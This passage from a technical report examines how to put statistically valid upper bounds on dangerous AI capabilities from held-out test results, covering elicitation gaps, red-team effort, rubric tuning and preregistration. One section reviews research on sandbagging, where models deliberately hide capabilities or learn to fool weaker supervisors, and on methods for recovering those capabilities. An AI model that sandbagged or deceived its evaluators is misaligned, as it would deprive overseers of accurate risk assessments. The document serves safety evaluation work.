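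The guarantees in the table assume that the human labels are correct and that the calibration successes represent the model's own.

| Method | Human labels it uses | Coverage at the actual sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Flag bound divided by sensitivity bound | Confirmed successes | Guaranteed |
| Projection | Confirmed successes and failures | Guaranteed |
| Rogan-Gladen with normal or bootstrap interval | Confirmed successes and failures | Approximate |
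| Test of Feng and colleagues | Sample of the model's outputs | Approximate |
| Prediction-powered inference, default and PPI++ | Sample of the model's outputs | Approximate |
| Prediction-powered inference with betting intervals | Sample of the model's outputs | Guaranteed |

### When the rubric changes

A judge scores outputs against a rubric, a written list of what counts as a success, and evaluators often want to improve the rubric after seeing the judge's errors. Suppose they read the two flagged runs, decide that neither was a real success, and add an instruction to disregard attacks of that kind. The judge rescores the same 200 outputs and flags none, and the bound appears to fall from 4.6% to 2.3%.

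This tunes the judge's instructions on the held-out set, which makes the 2.3% bound invalid, just as tuning the model's instructions would. The added sentence might also make the judge miss real successes that resemble the two outputs it now ignores, and the old outputs may contain no such successes to reveal the problem. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid the tuning problem. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method's validity depends on predictions made independently of the data used for inference.

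The sensitivity figure no longer applies either, because the judge caught 45 of 50 successes under the old rubric. Rescoring those 50 under the new rubric is enough to replace the figure if nobody used them to make the revision. But if the evaluators read the five missed successes and described each one in the new rubric, the judge may now catch all 50 without being any better at catching others.

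The revised judge therefore needs outputs from new tasks that were not used in the revision. Feng and colleagues likewise require a separate validation set for choosing a judge, or a Bonferroni correction if the evaluator reuses the calibration data.

Evaluators can avoid new runs by revising the rubric on tuning outputs, or by leaving some held-out outputs unread and unscored until the rubric is frozen. With 200 independent outputs, they could use 100 to revise the rubric, freeze it, and have the judge score the other 100. If the judge flags none of those, and catches 45 of 50 confirmed successes not used in the revision, the upper bound is 4.6%.

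## Does the bound say anything about stronger elicitation than was tested?

Even with perfect grading and tasks from the right population, a valid bound covers only the configuration that the developer ran. A safety claim concerns the best configuration that users, attackers or later researchers could reach. If $p_c$ is the capability rate under the tested configuration and $p_{\max}$ is the highest rate within their reach, then

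$$p_{\max}=p_c+(p_{\max}-p_c).$$

Held-out trials bound $p_c$. The difference in brackets is the elicitation gap, and further trials with the same configuration do nothing to limit it.

The gap can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory flaw) in a security benchmark, and that a new agent design, Project Naptime, raised this rate to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. If an evaluator had run the original configuration on 100 independent tasks and seen 5 successes, the 95% upper bound would have been about 10%. A hundred times as much data, with 500 successes in 10,000 tasks, would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, even further below what the model could do.

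A low token limit can also keep a capability from showing up, however many runs are done. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no tested model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a budget of 10 million, 100 failed runs would give an upper bound of 2.95% on the success rate, and 10,000 would give 0.03%. Neither bound would apply to an attacker willing to pay for 30 million tokens.

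*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are needed only to measure average performance, and that an evaluator can find the best achievable result by making a few runs and having people clear obstacles such as refusals and CAPTCHAs. This is good advice for finding successes, but if five such runs all fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 45%, even for the configuration tested.

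### Repeated attempts

Repeated independent attempts are a kind of stronger elicitation, and a bound can be extended to cover them by arithmetic. As calculated earlier, a 1% success rate per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The calculation is exact for an attacker who makes one attempt at each of 100 targets drawn independently from the task population.

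For 100 attempts at the same target, 63% is the most the attacker can expect. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, average the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts over the tasks:

$$p^{(k)}=\mathbb E_{t\sim D}\bigl[1-(1-q(t))^k\bigr]\le 1-(1-p)^k.$$

When success rates differ across tasks, using the average rate can overstate the result of repeated attempts. This follows from Jensen's inequality, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives the same warning. If the model always solves 1% of targets and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. If it has a 10% chance on each of a tenth of the targets and no chance on the others, 100 attempts raise its success rate from 1% to 10%.

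An upper bound $U$ for one attempt therefore gives a valid but weak bound of $1-(1-U)^k$ for $k$ attempts. If one attempt at each of 100 tasks produces no successes, the bound for 100 attempts is 95%. If the evaluator instead makes all 100 attempts on every held-out task, as with the ten attacks on each simulated network, and none succeeds, the bound for the whole series is 2.95%.

Kazdan and colleagues forecast the results of many attempts from a small sample by fitting a beta distribution to the tasks' success rates. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per task than those of earlier methods, but they are estimates rather than bounds. When every sampled attempt fails, the best-fitting rate is zero, so the forecast is also zero for any number of attempts.

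These calculations don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct. Attackers usually get that feedback, because they can see whether an exploit worked.

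### When the evaluator's effort stands in for the attacker's

For other kinds of elicitation, the evaluator needs a reason to think that the tested configuration is at least as good as any that an attacker would use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes replacing the attacker with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as the attackers it stands in for. If no attacker can build a configuration with a higher rate than the red team's, the elicitation gap is zero and the held-out bound also applies to any configuration an attacker could build.

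Whether the red team is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with those of all the attackers together, since a single success by any attacker would defeat the claim. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. The comparison also requires stating what resources attackers are assumed to have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer's framework for linking elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but calls for more detail on those resources.

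The argument only works for a fixed deployment. Once the weights are public, attackers can use any new elicitation method, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can match the elicitation efforts of the entire machine-learning research community. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the elicitation as methods improve and respond to the results.

OpenAI tried this approach before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker with perhaps a seven-figure computing budget who could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cyber attacks with its own reinforcement-learning tools. For cyber, it trained the model on easier hacking challenges, used a public benchmark to decide when to stop, and held out the professional-level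 challenges for the final test.

The released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. A bound computed from the refusals would not have applied to the fine-tuned model. Overall, the fine-tuned models fell short of OpenAI o3, which the company had rated below its High capability level. This result is useful evidence about what attackers with the assumed resources could do in 2025, but anyone can apply later methods to the same weights.

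The comparison of effort has no measured error rate, unlike the bound. Suppose experts estimate a 20% chance that some attacker will find a better configuration. A 95% upper bound then supports the safety claim with only 75% confidence, by the union bound, and unlimited testing of the same configuration could raise this only to 80%.

### The inability argument

AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have built this comparison into a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary capabilities. They break this down as follows:

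1. List the easiest ways the model could enable serious harm, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for these attacks, and set a score that would indicate danger.
3. Show that the model scores below that level.
4. Show that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, through either poor setup or the model's deliberate underperformance.

A held-out bound can support the claim about the score, but the claim about elicitation needs separate evidence. How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. At the strictest level, evaluators use the tuning set to keep improving prompts, tools, agent code and fine-tuning until they see no failures caused by poor setup and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers then check the documentation and transcripts.

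Diminishing returns show that the evaluators have exhausted their own ideas, but a new idea can still produce a jump in performance, as Project Naptime did. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may keep their improvements secret and that a state may have better training data, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. They also assume, without support, that poor setup and deliberate underperformance are the only important sources of under-elicitation.

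### Safety margins

Their remedy for secret improvements and better data is a conservative threshold, set low enough that a model below it would still not be dangerous with somewhat better elicitation. If the elicitation gap is at most $m$, then $U+m$ is a valid upper bound on $p_{\max}$. But a value for $m$ is hard to justify. For GPT-4 Turbo, $m$ would have had to be 66 percentage points for a single attempt.

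No single margin accounts for stronger elicitation, even when the only change is a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues extended each benchmark's usual budget and measured average gains of 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, and about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On AISI's 71 short cyber challenges, all ten tested models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports no plateau on two cyber ranges, where performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget.

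An evaluator could calibrate the margin on earlier models. Suppose they have measured the gain from intensive elicitation on 19 models, and the new model's gain is exchangeable with those. The chance that the new model's gain exceeds all 19 is at most 1/20, so the largest of the 19 gains is a 95% margin. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, which makes that chance higher than 1/20. The margin also covers only the form of intensive elicitation used on the earlier models.

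Another kind of margin comes from testing for easier "precursor" capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a better elicitation method could unlock both at once. The margin is least reliable when the model is close to the threshold, so AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises less confidence in such an argument as scores approach the level considered dangerous.

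### Fine-tuning and hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning is a stronger check in principle because it changes the model and doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. If a model holds back on the training tasks and loses reward by doing so, training should remove the behaviour. Researchers test this on models they have trained to hide a capability, so they know how much there is to recover.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) tested ways of recovering hidden capabilities in two kinds of model. Password-locked models perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Circuit-broken models have additional training that disrupts their internal activations, which makes the capability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability in both kinds, but activation steering, which alters activations as the model runs, did not. On a code-generation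 task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible.

A later method, described in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, partly reversed the negative result for steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set selected internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly, instead of only pushing them in that direction. On password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, this closed 99% and 94% of the gap between hidden and honest accuracy for two versions of Mistral-7B, and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Earlier steering attempts had failed on the same weights. However, the method needs examples of honest behaviour, and it still failed on circuit-broken models.

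Researchers keep developing new elicitation methods. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off a small share of the attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. They chose heads whose links to related heads weakened when the model underperformed. In four models instructed to underperform, this recovered more accuracy than switching off randomly chosen heads, and accuracy when the models answered honestly fell by at most 1.25 points.

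Blind tests are harder because the evaluators don't know which models are underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to identify the underperforming ones. The second team classified one model correctly without training the models, and two when it was allowed to train them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, which made detection difficult. Training on tasks other than those in the evaluation did not work.

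Evaluators may be unable to obtain good demonstrations of capabilities that exceed their own. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) therefore used weaker models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on their answers and then applying reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden performance, while reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to fool its supervisor. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports recovery of 88% to 99%. When the model could distinguish training from deployment, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science.

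These percentages could be used to correct the bound, as with a judge's missed successes. If elicitation recovers at least a share $r$ of the highest achievable rate, then $p_{\max}\le U/r$. A bound of 2.95% becomes 3.4% at $r=88\%$ and 8.2% at $r=36\%$. But the shares come from experiments in which researchers had hidden a capability they could already measure. As Redwood Research notes, such experiments can't test for capabilities beyond the level anyone has observed.

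### Teams as the sample

Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and a single investigating team cannot provide statistical guarantees. A finite-sample statement about elicitation would need a sample of teams working independently. A team would succeed if its configuration exceeded a stated rate. If $n$ teams and one future team are exchangeable, the chance that all $n$ fail and the next succeeds is at most $1/(n+1)$, by the argument already given for trials. Getting this bound below 5% takes at least 20 teams. Taylor and colleagues' team had 240 person-hours for the main game, so 20 such teams would need 4,800.

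If the teams are independent draws from a large population, the evaluator can also bound the share of that population that would find a configuration above a given success rate. Suppose 20 teams each freeze a configuration, and all 20 configurations fail the same 368 held-out tasks. With an error chance of 2.5%, even the best of the 20 has a success rate of at most 1%, by the earlier proof for the highest scorer on a fixed menu. With a further error chance of 2.5%, at most $1-0.025^{1/20}$, or 17%, of the population of teams would find a configuration with a success rate above 1%. If the configurations instead failed 36,800 tasks, the 1% would fall to 0.01%, but lowering the 17% would require more teams.

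Real teams are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. They read the same papers and often start from the same agent code, so 20 teams may fail for one shared reason. Such dependence would invalidate the 17% bound even if the teams were exchangeable. Attackers also differ from evaluators in their money, data, time and motives, and nobody can draw a random sample of them.

Future teams are also a problem because they can build on what earlier teams learned. A team working on the *Elicitation Game* models in 2026 could use reference-grafting, while a team in 2025 could not, so swapping their places would change the probabilities. Treating methods instead of teams as the sample has the same problem, since researchers choose and invent methods in response to earlier failures. Once one attacker publishes a successful configuration, others can copy it, so a 17% bound on the share of teams that would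 discover it does not limit how many could use it.

### The view that tests supply only lower bounds

Some researchers conclude that tests cannot put an upper bound on a model's capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a "commonplace" that tests give only lower bounds.

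Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this view into a mathematical model. Danger runs along a single scale, and the model under test has a true level $y$. Tests for higher levels always fail. The estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test detects, so it can't exceed $y$. If $r(u)$ is the tests' sensitivity at level $u$, the chance that the estimate is no higher than $a$ is

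$$\Pr(\hat y\le a)=\exp\left(-\int_a^{y}r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the sensitivity $k$ is constant, the estimate falls more than $d$ below the true level with probability $e^{-kd}$. An evaluator who knows $k$ can therefore use $\hat y+\ln(20)/k$ as an upper bound, which is at or above the true level with probability at least 95%. At a sensitivity of 3 per level, the margin is about one level. Where there are no tests, the sensitivity is zero and the formula gives no finite margin. Bova and colleagues expect that the distribution will usually be difficult to measure accurately, and poor elicitation would lower the sensitivity by an unknown amount.

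The lower-bound view is therefore right about claims that cover every possible method, but it is too strong as an objection to claims about a named group of attackers using a fixed deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* itself accepts that tests could assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. It considers this likely when the attackers are amateurs with few resources, but doubtful when they are states.

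## How do evaluators use held-out data in practice, and what would a valid procedure look like?

Most published guidance for evaluators recommends taking final results from tasks nobody tuned on. It is less helpful on how many such tasks a safety claim needs and what to do when a held-out run goes wrong, both of which affect the confidence bound.

### Repairing failures on the final test

In 2024, METR, an independent evaluator, proposed a procedure in which evaluators improve an agent on a "dev suite" of tasks and then score it on a separate test suite. The procedure also lets evaluators repair some failures on the test suite, which a strict held-out test would not allow.

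METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A refusal is one example, and a bug that cuts off the instructions is another. Evaluators should deal with every spurious failure on the test suite by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing it, or counting the run as a success. They leave "real" failures alone, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. If a fix for one task might cause trouble on others, METR calls the failure a "tradeoff", and evaluators may treat it as either spurious or real.

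Changing the agent in response to held-out runs is tuning on the held-out set, but here it does no harm to the upper bound. Let $X$ be the number of held-out tasks that the frozen configuration solves unaided, and $Y$ the number after repairs. If no repair turns a success into a failure, $Y\ge X$. The exact bound never falls as the count rises, so

$$\Pr(p\le U(Y))\ge\Pr(p\le U(X))\ge1-\delta,$$

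where $p$ is the rate of the frozen configuration. This holds however generous the evaluators are in calling failures spurious. METR has a rule that matches the proof's condition: evaluators must not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the total score.

Suppose an agent solves 2 of 100 held-out tasks and refuses 4 others. Counting the refusals as successes gives 6 of 100 and raises the 95% upper bound from 6.2% to 11.5%. If the evaluators decided beforehand to count every refusal this way, 11.5% bounds the combined rate of successes and refusals. It therefore also bounds the success rate of an attacker who removes the refusals, provided that removing them does not change the results on other tasks. Fixing the agent and rerunning the four tasks would probably give a count below 6, but the resulting bound would be guaranteed only for the original agent, because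 nobody has tested the repaired agent on unused tasks.

Counting spurious failures as successes makes the lower bound unreliable. With 2 successes in 100 tasks, the bound is 0.36%, but counting 4 spurious failures as successes raises it to 2.6%. If the agent truly solves 2% of tasks and spuriously fails another 4%, this method puts the lower bound above the true rate of 2% in 56% of tests. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is dangerous should therefore count only unaided successes.

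Under METR's advice, evaluators may exclude a high-scoring task if they have specific evidence that the model had memorised the solution. Removing successes after seeing the results can make the upper bound too low, so it is safer to include such tasks when calculating the upper bound and exclude them when calculating the lower one.

METR also asks evaluators to read every test run that did not get full marks and describe what went wrong. This helps catch spurious failures, but it turns the test suite into tuning tasks for the team's next agent. METR presented the whole scheme as reasoned guesses from experience and had not yet run a full evaluation with it.

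### How much to hold out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators use three sets with no tasks in common: two to five items to explore by hand, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final reported evaluation. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. The network calls tuning on the reporting data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

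The conditioning argument fully supports this separation, and the exploratory items count as part of the tuning set. The recommended proportions are harder to defend for a safety claim.

| Total tasks | Held out | 95% bound, no successes | 95% bound, one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |

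With 100 tasks, no result on a held-out set of the recommended size can exclude a success rate of 9%. With 1,000 tasks, only the largest recommended held-out set can exclude 1%, and only if the model has no successes. A developer who tuned on 200 tasks and held out 800 could exclude 1% with as many as three successes, and with none the bound would be 0.37%. These figures assume that the tasks are unrelated. If the 1,000 tasks are 100 families of ten, a 30% held-out set contains only 30 families, and the bound with no successes is 9.5%, the same as with 100 unrelated tasks.

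The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. For a safety claim, the absolute size of the held-out set matters at least as much, because it determines the lowest bound the test can give. The percentages are better suited to the guidance's own subject, which is mainly running existing question sets with automatic grading. The guidance leaves agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results largely to other documents.

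Developers have a good reason to want a large tuning set. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But tuning tasks can be public or easier ones, so a developer with few tasks from the population the claim covers should save most of them for the final test.

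The network refers evaluators to the institute's own checklist for more detail on the three-way split. The checklist includes setting a baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis, running a pilot study and avoiding data leakage. Choosing the analysis before the test prevents an evaluator from computing several bounds and reporting the smallest. The pilot has to use tuning tasks, and so do the small debugging runs that the network recommends before a full evaluation.

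Both bodies also want evaluators to record what they tried, including what didn't work. The bound from an untouched set doesn't depend on this record, but the record helps readers judge whether the elicitation was serious, and it becomes essential if someone later finds that held-out results had reached the team.

### The American draft and the European code

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on these evaluations, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network was still building on the draft in July.

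*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the draft's statistical advice. The draft distinguishes two sources of variation, the sampling of test items and the randomness in a model's answers. Together they make up the variance of an average score when the aim is to generalize to new tasks. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format and the task environment. A confidence bound doesn't account for these effects either, because it treats the format and environment as fixed.

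NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want several runs to be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their study of 14 models. An agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks each time, and evaluators can distinguish the two only by repeating runs.

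Repeated runs can reveal tasks that an attacker could rely on the model to complete. But as with repeated attacks on one network, they don't lower the upper bound on the model's success rate for single attempts at new tasks. Lowering that bound requires testing on more tasks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. According to the International Network's summary, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that a result comes from the thing under test and not from a flaw in the method. A score on tasks that the developer also used for tuning lacks internal validity if the developer presents it as performance on new tasks. A properly held-out set removes this flaw. It doesn't establish external validity, because the tasks may still differ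 from real attacks, or reproducibility, because others also need the configuration to reproduce the result.

### Registering the plan

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and deposit a written plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. The deposit can be private, which matters when the tasks are dangerous. After collecting and analysing the data, evaluators file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Preregistration of this kind comes from fields such as medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives.

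The proof of coverage doesn't require registration. If a developer fixes the configuration, the number of tasks and the method beforehand, the bound is valid even if nobody else knows about the plan. Registration adds a time stamp that outsiders can check, instead of relying only on the developer's claim that the plan was fixed beforehand.

*PREP-Eval* has evaluators explore the data for unexpected patterns before the planned analysis, and they may then adjust the analysis plan, which could invalidate a bound. If they decide that some successes shouldn't count, disclosing the change lets readers object to it but doesn't restore the 95% coverage. The report should give the registered bound whatever they find, with any revised figure beside it. The procedure is also meant to run in cycles, with each evaluation informing the goals of the next. If the results of one cycle influence the next configuration,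 the next cycle needs new held-out tasks.

A developer could also run the evaluation first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers with the power to require changes would discourage this. Withholding the tasks from the developer would be more effective, because the developer could not practise on them in secret. NIST's programme of sequestered datasets offers this in principle, but it is at an early stage. PYMNTS reports that NIST cautioned against overinterpreting the first results because the initial version has few datasets and tasks. Withholding the tasks also stops working if a developer can submit one version after another and see each score.

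### What a reported zero supports

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. Carro and colleagues criticise recent cards from some of the largest companies for giving very little information about why they include particular benchmarks, whether the company ran others and omitted them, and whether the test data overlap with the training data. Omitted tests are a problem for a safety claim in the same way as omitted safeguard settings. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only those with a zero, the published zeros will be partly due to luck.

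Research papers often leave the configuration unclear too. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what the runs cost, and none fully specified the software environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain.

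OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators of agents report the claim, the tasks, the tested system with its tools and safeguards, the budget in tokens and attempts, the elicitation methods, and checks for problems such as refusals and leaked answers. A report with all of this would largely define the capability rate. But the list omits the number of independent tasks, whether anyone tuned on them, how many configurations the evaluators compared, and a confidence interval. An evaluator could follow it completely and still report a success rate of zero without the information readers need to calculate a bound.

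OpenAI's advice on disqualified successes is more useful for this purpose. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. After human reviewers discounted successes that exploited shortcuts in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which successes they rejected and how much this changed the result. A reader who has the success counts with and without the rejected successes can compute a cautious upper bound from the higher count and a cautious lower bound from the lower one.

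To bound a model's success rate on new challenges from a score of zero, evaluators need to know how many separate challenges it attempted. The 21% bound for Gemini 3 Pro could be calculated only because Google DeepMind stated the number of challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, but the range is a single network. However many attempts the model made, the upper bound at 95% confidence on the share of similar networks it could break into is therefore also 95%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on Irregular's Elite challenges, which can't be converted into a bound without knowing how many challenges there were. Five unrelated challenges would give a bound of 45%, and twenty would give 14%.

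Some conclusions are judgements about particular models rather than rates. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, draws on several kinds of evidence to argue that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A held-out test could contribute to that judgement, but going from a bound to "unlikely" requires a prior judgement about how common such capabilities are.

### A full procedure on invented data

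Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can rarely break into servers that run open-source software. The evaluators start with the claim they hope to make, that its success rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence.

They then define the population by grouping a public register of 12,000 server programs into 9,000 families, because many of the programs are copies or variants of others. For each family in the test, they will build two small networks with different vulnerabilities, and the model will get one attempt at each, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Each family is one trial, and the trial is a success if the model breaks into either network. Each server holds a random secret string, and breaking in means retrieving it, so ordinary software can do the grading. If the evaluators had needed an AI judge, they would also have had to measure how many successes it misses.

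Excluding a rate of 5% takes 59 families if the plan allows no successes, 93 if it allows one and 124 if it allows two. The evaluators guess that the true rate is about 1%. At that rate, the three plans would exclude a 5% rate 55%, 76% and 87% of the time, so the evaluators choose 124 families. They want another 40 for tuning, so they draw 164 at random from the 9,000 and randomly assign 40 of those to the tuning set, without splitting any family between the tuning and held-out sets. An expert who is not on the tuning team then breaks into every network once to confirm that it can be done.

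#### Tuning and freezing

The tuning team works with the 40 tuning families and with public hacking challenges, which are easier and show more clearly which changes help. Over six weeks, the team tries 31 configurations and reads every transcript. The best configuration solves one of the 40 families, while the first solved none. The calculation of the bound will not include the 31 attempts or the one success.

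The team freezes that configuration, and before anyone runs it on a held-out network, the evaluators register:

- the model snapshot, the prompts, the agent code, the sampling settings and the token limit;
- the list of 124 held-out families, in encrypted form;
- the definitions of a trial and a success;
- the exact one-sided 95% bound as the method of analysis, and 5% as the threshold;
- the rule that the model attempts every network once, and that the result is final when all 248 attempts are over.

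#### Running and grading

At $200 an attempt, the run costs $49,600. The model retrieves one secret string, which gives 1 success in 124 families and an upper bound of 3.8%.

The transcript of that success shows that the model got in with a default password the builders had left on the server by mistake. Some of the evaluators want to exclude it because the model never found the planted vulnerability, but any retrieval of the string counts as a success under the registered definition, so it stays in the count.

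There is also one deviation to report. During an attempt on another family, a disk failed and destroyed both the server and the record of the run. The plan has no rule for lost runs. The evaluators count the family as a success, which, like METR's treatment of spurious failures, can only raise the upper bound. The result is now 2 of 124 and the bound is 4.99%, just under the threshold. They can write:

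> With 95% confidence, this model in the registered configuration breaks into at least one of two test networks for fewer than 5% of the program families in the register, when given one attempt of up to 50 million tokens at each network. We tested 124 randomly drawn families and counted two as successes, including one whose run was lost.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The two sentences above let a reader answer both questions. They describe test networks built around known kinds of vulnerability, so they don't support claims about defended company networks, an attacker with a better agent, or an attacker who can make a hundred attempts.

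### The same result after one unplanned look

Now suppose that, a week before the freeze, an engineer ran a draft of the agent on ten of the held-out families to check that the networks would start. The engineer saw in the transcripts that the agent gave up on slow login pages, so the engineer set a longer timeout. Everything else happened as before, and the final count was again 2 of 124.

The formula still gives 4.99%, but the evaluators can no longer claim 95% confidence in it, because the proof of coverage doesn't apply when ten of the 124 families have influenced the configuration. The figure may well be true anyway, since a longer timeout is more likely to have raised the count than lowered it.

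Since they know which ten families the engineer used, they can move those to the tuning set. The other 114 are still independent of everything that went into the configuration. If both counted successes are among the 114, the upper bound is 5.4%, and the developer can no longer claim a rate below 5%. The result now supports a weaker statement:

> With 95% confidence, this model breaks into at least one of two test networks for fewer than 5.5% of the program families in the register, when run in the registered configuration with one attempt of up to 50 million tokens at each network. We tested 114 randomly drawn families and counted two as successes, including one whose run was lost. We excluded ten other families because an engineer had seen runs on them before the configuration was final.

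The evaluators have to exclude the ten families regardless of the results on them in the final run. If they excluded the families only when doing so lowered the bound, they would be selecting data based on the results.

Had the engineer run the draft on all 124 families and read the transcripts, no untouched families would remain. The corrections for reuse depend on limiting what the team could have learned, and 248 transcripts reveal far too much for a useful correction. The evaluators could then write only this:

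> For one of 124 program families, the model broke into at least one of two test networks. We lost a run on another family. We had also used these families to develop the configuration, so we give no upper bound.

To make the original claim, they would have to draw 124 new families from the register, build 248 more networks and pay for another run. They can do this because they defined the population before the first test and most of the register is still unused. A developer with 124 hand-written tasks and no register would first have to work out what population new tasks should come from.

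It also matters when the engineer reads the transcripts. If the engineer had read them only after the final run, the original claim would still hold for the frozen configuration. The longer timeout would then be an improvement for the next agent, which would need new held-out families.
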